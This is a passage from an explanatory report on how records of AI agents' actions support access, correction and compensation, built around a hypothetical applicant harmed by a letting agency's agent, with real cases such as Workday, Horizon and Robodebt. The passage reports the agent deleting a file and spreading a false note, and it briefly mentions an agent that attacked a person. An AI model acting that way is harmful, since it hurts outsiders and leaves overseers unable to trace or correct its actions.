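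Pseudonyms may also weaken Ana's legal rights. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that a September proposal would exclude pseudonymised data from the definition of personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. If that became law, Ana might have no right of access against a company that held only her code.

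**Separately held indexes.** The agency can hold the records while another organisation holds the index of which codes appear in them. Agency staff then have to ask the index holder before they can look someone up, and the index holder cannot read the records. The agency also has to encrypt the records so that its staff cannot search the text for Ana's name. The index holder could still infer some things about a person, for example that they probably had money trouble if a debt adviser's agent made many entries in one week. The protection fails if the two organisations work together or a thief breaks into both.

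With encrypted search, a storage company can find records that it cannot read. The agency labels each encrypted record with a secret token for the applicant it concerns. To find applicant 7's records, the agency sends her token, and the company returns every record that has it. The company learns how many records matched and whether the agency has made the same search before. If it knew from elsewhere that only one applicant had 200 records, it could identify her when a search returned that many. Some methods hide these patterns but need more computing. Encryption does little to restrain the agency. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* points out that whoever holds the key can recover the text, and that the key holder for an audit log is the party under audit.

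A shared log can hold just the digests while each company keeps its own text. A thief who copied the log would get nothing readable, provided the software added random characters to each item before computing its digest. Without them, the thief could guess a short note such as "payment risk" and check the guess against the digest. The owner can also delete the text without breaking the chain. This helps with storage limits, but it would equally help an agency that wanted to hide E1.

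Model vendors have similarly started to leave content with their customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction separately and then discarding it would miss some cases. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for this reason, but many regulated companies found this hard to accept. Under the new scheme, they can store the data in their own cloud accounts, with their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI staff see only the type and severity of an alert.

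These schemes protect an operator's secrets from its vendor. They help Ana much less, because checks for dangers such as cyberattacks and stolen credentials are unlikely to flag a false note about a tenant. They can also leave the only copy of the evidence with the company she is complaining about.

**Threshold access** splits a key among several parties so that no single one can open the records. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. To split the key 1,234 among three holders, software picks a random slope, such as 166, and calculates points on the line 1,234 + 166*x*. The holders receive the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 1,400, 1,566 and 1,732. Any two points determine the line, and its value at *x* = 0 is the key. One point alone is compatible with any key. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

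Suppose each holder would wrongly approve 5% of improper requests and respond to 90% of proper ones, independently of the others.

| Who must approve | Improper requests that succeed | Proper requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, with no others | 5% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three | 0.01% | 73% |

Requiring two of three holders to agree is better on both counts than relying on a single holder, but every request takes longer. The advantage shrinks if the holders share an employer or copy each other's decisions.

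**Destroying keys.** If each person's records have their own key, the agency can erase Ana's history by destroying hers. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups, and leaves the chain of digests intact because it covers the encrypted text. The ranking in E3 concerns 40 people, so the software would have to encrypt each applicant's line separately. Nobody can prove that every copy of a key has been destroyed. An agency could also destroy a key to suppress a complaint, but splitting the key between the agency and two other holders would prevent this, since those two could still rebuild it.

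### Ana's request from start to finish

A possible design combines several of these methods. When Ana applies, the agency confirms her phone number and gives her an applicant number. Its software encrypts her records, labels them with her pseudonym and splits her key between the agency, a tenants' association and an outside auditor. The association also holds the index. On day 60, her request would go as follows:

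1. **Identity check.** Ana gives her applicant number. The agency sends a one-time code to the phone number it confirmed when she applied, ignoring any new number in the request. It also compares the date of birth on her identity document with her application. It records that she passed but does not keep a copy of the document.
2. **Search.** The agency sends Ana's pseudonym to the association, which returns the numbers of the records for E1 to E4 and E6. E6 is on the list because the software linked the deleted file to the search in E1.
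3. **Approval.** The auditor confirms that the identity check took place and supplies its share of the key. With its own share, the agency can now open Ana's records but nobody else's.
4. **Redaction.** A member of staff removes details about other people.
5. **Answer.** Ana receives the history and the name of the partner agency, which she can ask about E5. The association logs the search under her pseudonym, so she can later check whether anyone else has looked her up.

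| Event | What Ana receives | What the agency withholds |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The agent attached a judgment with a different date of birth, and where it found the judgment | The namesake's date of birth, address and debt |
| E2 | The note, its time and its source | Nothing |
| E3 | Her rank, and the fact that the agent read the note | The other 39 applicants' names and ranks |
| E4 | What the sub-agent sent and to whom | Any other applicants in the message |
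| E6 | What the agent deleted and when | Other people's details in the deleted file |

Suppose an ex-partner who knows Ana's date of birth and applicant number sends a convincing fake passport. The request fails because the code goes to Ana's phone. The agency replies that it could not confirm the person's identity. It would use the same words if it had no file, because even admitting that Ana had applied could reveal where she was looking for a home. The agency also warns Ana about the attempt.

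The namesake could send a genuine passport in the name of Ana Ruiz. The checks on date of birth and the code would stop them from seeing Ana's file, but that file also contains data about the namesake, namely their court judgment. If the software also indexed the judgment by its court reference, the namesake could prove their identity with the court papers. They would then learn that the agency had attached their judgment to another applicant's file, but not who that applicant was.

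Strict checks also turn away honest people, such as those who have lost their phone. If 10 of 1,000 requests came from impostors, a check that stopped 90% of impostors but wrongly refused 5% of genuine applicants would let one impostor through and refuse about 50 genuine people. The agency would need to offer those people another route, such as a visit to its office. A former partner who had Ana's phone could still pass the code check. A small agency would also have to buy the system as a service because it could not run it alone.

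Jenkins and colleagues suggest judging such systems by whether each party can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. The design does fairly well for Ana and the namesake. It would do badly for someone the agent described but never named, because there would be no identifier to turn into a code. It also doesn't extend beyond the letting agency. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, privacy protection for logs that several organisations need to combine still needs to be specified in more detail.

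### How much should operators record?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes by default, along with the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The best reason to record this much is that nobody can tell in advance which steps will matter, as with the note in E2. But that reason would also justify recording almost anything, and a breach of the records would expose what the agent had considered saying about all 40 applicants.

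The agency could also keep only consequential actions. LangChain's customers can already set rules that keep selected traces longer, such as those with errors or a particular tag. A rule for messages to other companies would save E4 but lose E1 and E2, which happened in an earlier session and produced no error. The rule would have to extend every trace the message drew on, before those traces expired. If E4 happened on day 20 and the agency kept traces for 14 days, the search would already be gone.

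A third possibility is to keep very few records and compensate people without asking them to prove what happened. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme covers many injuries without proof of fault. A similar fund for agent errors would involve far less surveillance and would help people who could never obtain a trace. But paying Ana would not remove the note from either agency's files, and her next landlord might receive it too. The fund would also give operators little reason to improve if careful and careless ones paid the same amount into it.

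For agents that make or influence decisions about people, the most defensible arrangement is probably to encrypt full traces and keep them for a few months, and to keep a smaller record of sources, recipients and times for longer. If an action affected an outsider, the traces that led to it would also be kept longer. People affected could be compensated without proof if the records were missing through no fault of their own. An agent that only summarises public web pages for its user probably needs no more than a few days of traces.

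## How does a reconstruction lead to correction or compensation?

Suppose Ana's request succeeds and she has the whole history from E1 to E6. The partner agency still holds her double deposit, and both agencies still have the note. To put things right, the agencies have to tell the people affected, correct the source and every copy, reverse what they can, and pay compensation for any harm that remains.

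### Five steps for Ana

If the letting agency discovers the mistake before Ana does, it may have no duty to tell her. Article 34 of the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about a personal data breach that puts them at high risk, but a breach means a failure of security, such as a hack or a misdirected email. Attaching a namesake's judgment to a file probably doesn't count. Notice can also come late. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 83 days to contact Services Australia.

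The next step is to correct the source of the mistake, which is Ana's file at the agency. Article 16 gives her the right to have the agency correct it. The court database is accurate, because the namesake did owe the money. If the agency only deletes the judgment from Ana's file, its agent may attach it again the next time it searches for her name. The agency therefore needs to keep a short entry recording that the judgment with this court reference belongs to somebody else.

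When the agency corrects Ana's data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Ana asks, the agency must also tell her who those recipients are. The partner then has its own duty to keep accurate data. The agency also has to deal with the note in its agent's memory, including any old versions that the memory service has kept.

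Anything an agent derived from the note also needs correcting. If the partner's agent read the note and wrote its own memory, such as "ask for a larger deposit", the partner would need data-flow labels or a record of sources to find that memory.

Ana may also want to wait before demanding deletion, because the wrong records are her evidence. Article 18 lets her require the agency to keep the data but stop using it if she needs it for a legal claim. She can ask for the same restriction while the agency checks whether the data is accurate.

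The partner can reverse the deposit by refunding the extra half. The letting agency can rank the 40 applicants again, but another tenant now lives in the flat and did nothing wrong. The remaining losses might look like this, with invented amounts:

| Effect on Ana | Can an agency reverse it? | What is left to pay |
|---|---|---|
| She borrowed an extra €1,000 for the deposit for three months, at 12% a year | Yes, by refunding it | €30 in interest |
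| She lost the flat and rented a similar one for €100 more a month | No | Up to €1,200 for the first year |
| She spent weeks worrying and writing letters | No | Whatever a court thinks appropriate |

The second row depends on what would have happened without the note. Ana would have ranked 3rd, not 1st, so suppose she had a 25% chance of getting the flat. A court that asks whether she would probably have got it would award nothing, but one that puts a value on lost chances, as French courts can, might award a quarter of €1,200, or €300. The double deposit is easier to attribute to the note, which raised its probability from 10% to 90% on the figures used earlier. The note would therefore account for about eight in nine double deposits in cases like hers.

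### If E4 is missing

Now suppose the letting agency has no record that its sub-agent sent the note to the partner.

| Step | What happens without a record of E4 |
|---|---|
| Tell the people affected | The agency can still tell Ana about E1 to E3. |
| Correct the source | The agency can still correct her file. |
| Correct every copy | This fails. The agency does not know that the partner has a copy. |
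| Reverse the effects | The agency has no reason to ask the partner to refund the deposit. |
| Pay for the rest | The agency can argue that it had nothing to do with the deposit. |

The agency could honestly tell Ana that it had corrected everything while the partner went on treating her as a risk. An access request to the partner would fix this gap, but that approach wouldn't work for a partner that had never contacted her. The agency could send a correction to every company it has dealt with, but many of them would then learn for the first time that somebody had doubted Ana's ability to pay.

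In the United States, a missing record of E4 could end Ana's claim. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report suggested he might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit bureau, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names, much as the agent did in E1. A class action covered 8,185 people with the same kind of misleading alert in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed damages over the false alerts for the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses. The other 6,332 could not claim these damages because they had not shown that anyone outside the company received the alert.

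### Who has to prove what

Article 82 of the GDPR is probably Ana's best route to compensation in Europe. It covers financial loss and other harm, such as distress. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a second case about Austria's postal service, over its estimates of people's political leanings. The court held that a claimant must prove a breach of the GDPR, actual damage and a causal link between them, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. The company can then avoid paying only by proving that it was not in any way responsible.

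The company also bears some of the burden of proof on whether there was a breach. In another 2023 case, about a hack of Bulgaria's tax authority, the Court held that the organisation had to show that its security was adequate. A court might similarly expect the letting agency to show what it did to keep its files accurate, which would be difficult if the agency had no record of any check on the match in E1.

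If two companies are responsible for damage from the same use of data, each is liable for all the damage and can recover a share from the other afterwards. Ana then wouldn't have to establish how much each agency contributed before she was paid. The agencies might reply that writing the note and setting the deposit were separate uses of data.

Recent rulings make claims for distress possible but not lucrative. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to someone else who knew him. The Court of Justice held that feelings such as worry or annoyance can count as damage if the person proves them and their link to the breach. In *Bindl* (2025), decided under a parallel law for EU institutions, the EU's General Court awarded a man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully caused his IP address to be sent to the United States. In a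 2024 Latvian case, the Court of Justice also accepted that an apology can be enough if it fully makes up for the harm. A lawyer could easily cost Ana more than €400, so a claim like hers makes more sense as part of a group.

**Defective products.** The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. It covers products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules generally still apply to agents already on sale by then. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law.

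The new rules would do little for Ana even if her agency bought its agent next year. They cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not a larger deposit or a lost flat. She could argue that the agent corrupted her data, but the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, such as a letting agency's files.

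They suit a different kind of case. Suppose an agent that manages a building's heating turns it off in January, and a pipe bursts and floods a neighbour's home. The neighbour would have to prove that the agent was defective, that the flood caused the damage and that the defect caused the flood. Several rules make this easier:

1. If the neighbour presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within what is necessary and proportionate.
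2. The court can require the manufacturer to present this evidence in a form that is easy to understand. A file of 17,000 unexplained events might not be good enough.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.
5. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex, the neighbour only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

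The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It cannot reduce what it owes the neighbour by pointing out that a third party also contributed to the flood.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the building's manager ran the agent and deleted the trace, the manufacturer may have nothing to hand over. According to the directive's introduction, a court can presume a defect if the product lacked logging that the law required. This presumption would apply to a manufacturer that left out the logging, but not to a manager who switched it off. A company that builds an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so it could not blame a supplier for missing records.

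Because the company responsible can be hard to find, the three-year limit for claims runs from when the claimant knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. There is normally a final limit of ten years. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a business, which would probably exclude OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

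The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have come closer to covering Ana. It would have applied to fault-based claims against operators as well as developers. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the company refused, the court could have presumed that it had broken its duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court could also have presumed that the company's fault led to the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Outside the GDPR, most claims like Ana's now depend on each country's own law.

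| Route | What Ana would have to prove | What the company would have to prove | Does it cover her losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 82 | A breach, damage and a causal link | That it was in no way responsible | Yes |
| Product liability in the EU | A defect, damage and a causal link, with help from presumptions | An exemption, or facts that rebut a presumption | Probably not |
| National law on fault | Usually fault, damage and a causal link | Usually nothing | It depends on the country |
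| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A breach and a loss, or a wilful breach, which can bring $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss | Usually nothing | Only if a consumer reporting agency was involved |

### Did the software ever score them?

*Mobley v. Workday* is the largest current test of these problems, an American case about software employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley argues that Workday's AI recommendations discriminate by race, age and disability. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, four other plaintiffs over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

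The May 2025 order allowed older applicants to pursue their age claims together for the time being. Under American age discrimination law, such a case covers only people who join it, so applicants first had to hear about it. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that Mobley could notify them, and Workday could later argue that their situations were too different for a joint case. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period.

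The notice also covered people who were not known to have had an AI score. KCCR's *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* describes it as open to anyone who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and was at least 40 at the time. They had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit. The broad scope was sensible because applicants could not know which employers had switched on the AI features. One plan put to the court was to compare each person's applications with a list of those employers, then ask the employers how the software had rated the person. Applicants would have had to accept that employers would learn their names.

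More than 15,000 people joined the case, and in November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that, for the overwhelming majority, there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. The case concerns three features that each customer turns on and sets up for itself. In their statements, the plaintiffs describe being rejected by, or not hearing back from, 112 employers that had turned on at least one of the features and nearly 500 that had turned on none.

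If Workday is right about those figures, an applicant can infer almost nothing from a rejection about whether the AI was involved. To find out for one person, someone would have to match their applications to each employer's settings on the day they applied, and to any score the software produced. If a group included thousands of people whom no AI had assessed, they could also receive money meant for others. But applicants never see the settings or the scores, and requiring them to prove they were scored would favour a company that kept poor records. Workday also points out that, although the case is about age, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse it because the data from the case doesn't include it, which is another example of the missing-field problem.

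The court has not yet ruled on these arguments. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that the plaintiffs also want a class action covering Black and other protected applicants. The judge will hear both sides in March 2027. She has also let claims under California law continue because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

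A claimant who can produce the output but can't show damage can lose, as happened in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and the Georgia court that ruled against him noted that the journalist had not believed the claim and that Walters had not shown any harm from it. Ana's case is stronger on this point because the partner's agent acted on the note.

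### Who answers for an agent?

The letting agency is unlikely to escape liability in court by blaming its AI agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline had to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages because the chatbot had given him wrong information about a discount.

In its final report, tabled on 24 November 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee called for the law to be clear on who is accountable for an AI agent's actions. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) summarises Recommendation 22 as saying that the law must still be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which they would otherwise be responsible. Neely, a governance adviser, concludes that the quality of the records becomes the operator's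 own problem, and that operators need to build them before the first complaint.

The recommendation would give Ana somebody to sue, but by itself it does not settle which of the two agencies she should sue or who has to prove what. None of the committee's more than 40 recommendations has legal force yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Separately, the government is considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which Bot Mutiny lists among the options from its review of the Medicare incident. Information Age reports that ministers hope to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

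British committees have raised a different problem, which is how contracts between companies allocate responsibility. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. It also warns that gaps between regulators will leave some people without redress. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists liability and redress among ten gaps in British AI regulation.

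As long as the agency can pay Ana, its contract with its supplier need not matter much to her. The contract matters more if the fault is in the supplier's product and the agency is too small to do anything about it, because applicants at other agencies that use the product will have the same trouble.

### Three scandals that had to be rebuilt person by person

Governments have already tried to work out what faulty automated systems did to large numbers of people. In each of the three best-known cases, people were in Ana's position: they faced a demand for money and couldn't see how a computer had produced it. None of these cases involved AI agents.

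| | Post Office Horizon (UK) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | Robodebt (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | More than 900 convicted; about 10,000 eligible for redress | Nearly 70,000 parents applied; more than 40,000 recognised as victims | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts |
| Records | Detailed logs existed, but defendants often never got them | Scattered, incomplete and heavily blacked-out files | Good records of payments; old payslips often gone |
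| Time | Prosecutions from 1999; mass exoneration in 2024 | Redress began in 2020 and was still under way in 2025 | Main scheme from 2016; refunds from 2020; second settlement in 2025 |
| Money | More than £1 billion paid by June 2025 | More than €5 billion expected by 2022, and more since | About A$751 million refunded, plus settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million |
| When records were missing | Convictions quashed by category; fixed payments | €30,000 after a short check | Refunds without recalculating the debt |

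Horizon was accounting software that the Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. It sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office made the people who ran the branches cover the supposed losses or prosecuted them for theft and fraud. Fujitsu, which built the system, had transaction logs and an internal list of known errors. Its staff could also change branch accounts remotely. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, and Fujitsu held that evidence.

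A group of 555 claimants finally got much of this information through the courts and won in 2019. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but nearly four-fifths of that went on the legal and funding costs of the case, leaving about £12 million, or roughly £21,600 for each claimant.

In 2024, with hundreds of convictions still to review, Parliament quashed them by category instead of one at a time. The law covered people convicted of certain offences, between certain dates, while working in a Post Office branch that used Horizon, so nobody had to find the logs for a particular branch. Ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people. Those whose convictions were quashed can take £600,000 if they sign a statement that they did not commit the offence, or ask for a full assessment instead. People who repaid false shortfalls but were never convicted can take £75,000, or make a larger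 claim, which assessors can accept without full proof if that seems fair.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back years of childcare benefit, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork. It used nationality to select people for checks. When parents asked for their files, some received page after page of blacked-out text. The authority also kept a separate list of fraud suspicions, which is perhaps the closest historical match for Ana's note. The list covered more than 270,000 people, and an entry could count against someone long afterwards, even if the suspicion was wrong.

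The government promised €30,000 to each parent who passed a short initial check, and offered a full review to anyone who had lost more. The €30,000 payments arrived fairly quickly, but the full reviews took years because officials had to assemble each family's file and then work out what losing a house or a job had cost them. An alternative route later let parents describe what had happened to them and used standard amounts for each kind of damage, so their own account largely made up for the missing papers.

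Robodebt relied on a simple arithmetic error. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software divided the annual income by 26 fortnights and treated the person as earning A$1,000 in each one, including those in which they earned nothing. It then raised a debt for the benefits. To disprove the debt, people had to find payslips from up to seven years earlier, although the government had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

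This was also the easiest of the three to reverse. Once the government admitted that averaging was unlawful, it only had to establish whether it had used averaging for each person and how much they had paid, and its own records showed both. It refunded the money without working out what each person owed, and most people did not have to apply. Compensation for the distress took much longer, and the government agreed to the A$475 million settlement only in September 2025.

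In all three countries, progress came when officials relied on something they could look up, such as a date, an offence or a payment, instead of asking what had happened to each person. Reconstruction was still necessary. Parliament could clear people by category because 555 claimants had first shown in detail how Horizon failed. These scandals are also a little too hopeful as a comparison for agents, because each had one responsible body that could not go out of business. Ana's case involves two agencies and several suppliers, and no category of decision yet links her to other victims.

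### Should people have to prove their case at all?

The best argument for assessing each case is that people lose different things. Because of a false note, one applicant might lose €30 in interest and another a home near their child's school. A full assessment can also reveal copies that still need correcting, which a payment alone would not. And if an operator has to pay for the victim's full loss, it has a reason to prevent the next mistake.

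The best argument for fixed payments is that finding out exactly what each person lost can cost more than the loss. Suppose a perfect investigation costs *c* per claim and the fixed payment, *P*, equals the average genuine loss. Paying everyone is cheaper than investigating everyone if:

Share of claims that are unfounded < *c* ÷ *P*

If it costs €300 to investigate a claim worth €400, paying without investigation saves money unless more than 75% of claims are unfounded. Investigating small losses like most of Ana's is therefore rarely worth the money. This changes with larger sums, as in the Dutch case, where about 40% of parents who applied were not recognized as victims. If all of those claims were unfounded, paying everyone €30,000 would have saved money only if each investigation cost more than €12,000. A short check before payment was a reasonable compromise. The share of unfounded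 claims would also probably rise once people knew that nobody was checking.

Fixed payments are unfair to people with large losses unless they can ask for more, so the British and Dutch schemes both let people seek a full assessment.

Insurance can compensate the affected person when the operator has no money. It can also improve records, because insurers can charge less to operators that keep good traces and refuse to cover those that don't. In the United Kingdom, every motor insurer contributes to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar body could pay people defrauded over the phone by an agent that nobody can trace. This would only work if most operators had to buy insurance, however, and some insurers are moving away from covering AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional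 exclusions for generative AI.

A fund makes the most sense where records don't show what caused the harm. The US vaccine injury programme, funded by a small tax on each dose, has a table of injuries and time periods. If a listed injury appears within its period, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. A fund for agent errors could apply the same presumption when, for example, an applicant is refused or offered worse terms within six months of another person's record entering the applicant's file. Member states could set up something like this under the new product liability directive, which allows compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover from anyone liable, preferably without public money. Operators with better records could pay less into the fund.

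Whichever scheme a country chooses, it has to decide how to treat missing records. Suppose that with complete records, 60% of claims against an operator would succeed, and each successful claim would pay €1,000.

| Rule when records are missing | Average cost to the operator per claim | Does it pay to keep records? |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant loses | €0 | No, they add €600 |
| The claimant wins | €1,000 | Yes, they save €400 |
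| The fund pays | €0, apart from its contribution | No, unless the contribution rises |

The rule in the second row is the fairest if the law required the operator to keep the record, or if the operator deleted it after a complaint. It would be harsh on an operator that deleted traces on a lawful schedule before anybody complained, and it might push companies into keeping everything. In that case, a fund is a better source of payment. Ana would claim from the letting agency if its log of E4 should still have existed, and from the fund if the log had lawfully expired. Either way, the partner agency would still need to be told that the note was wrong.
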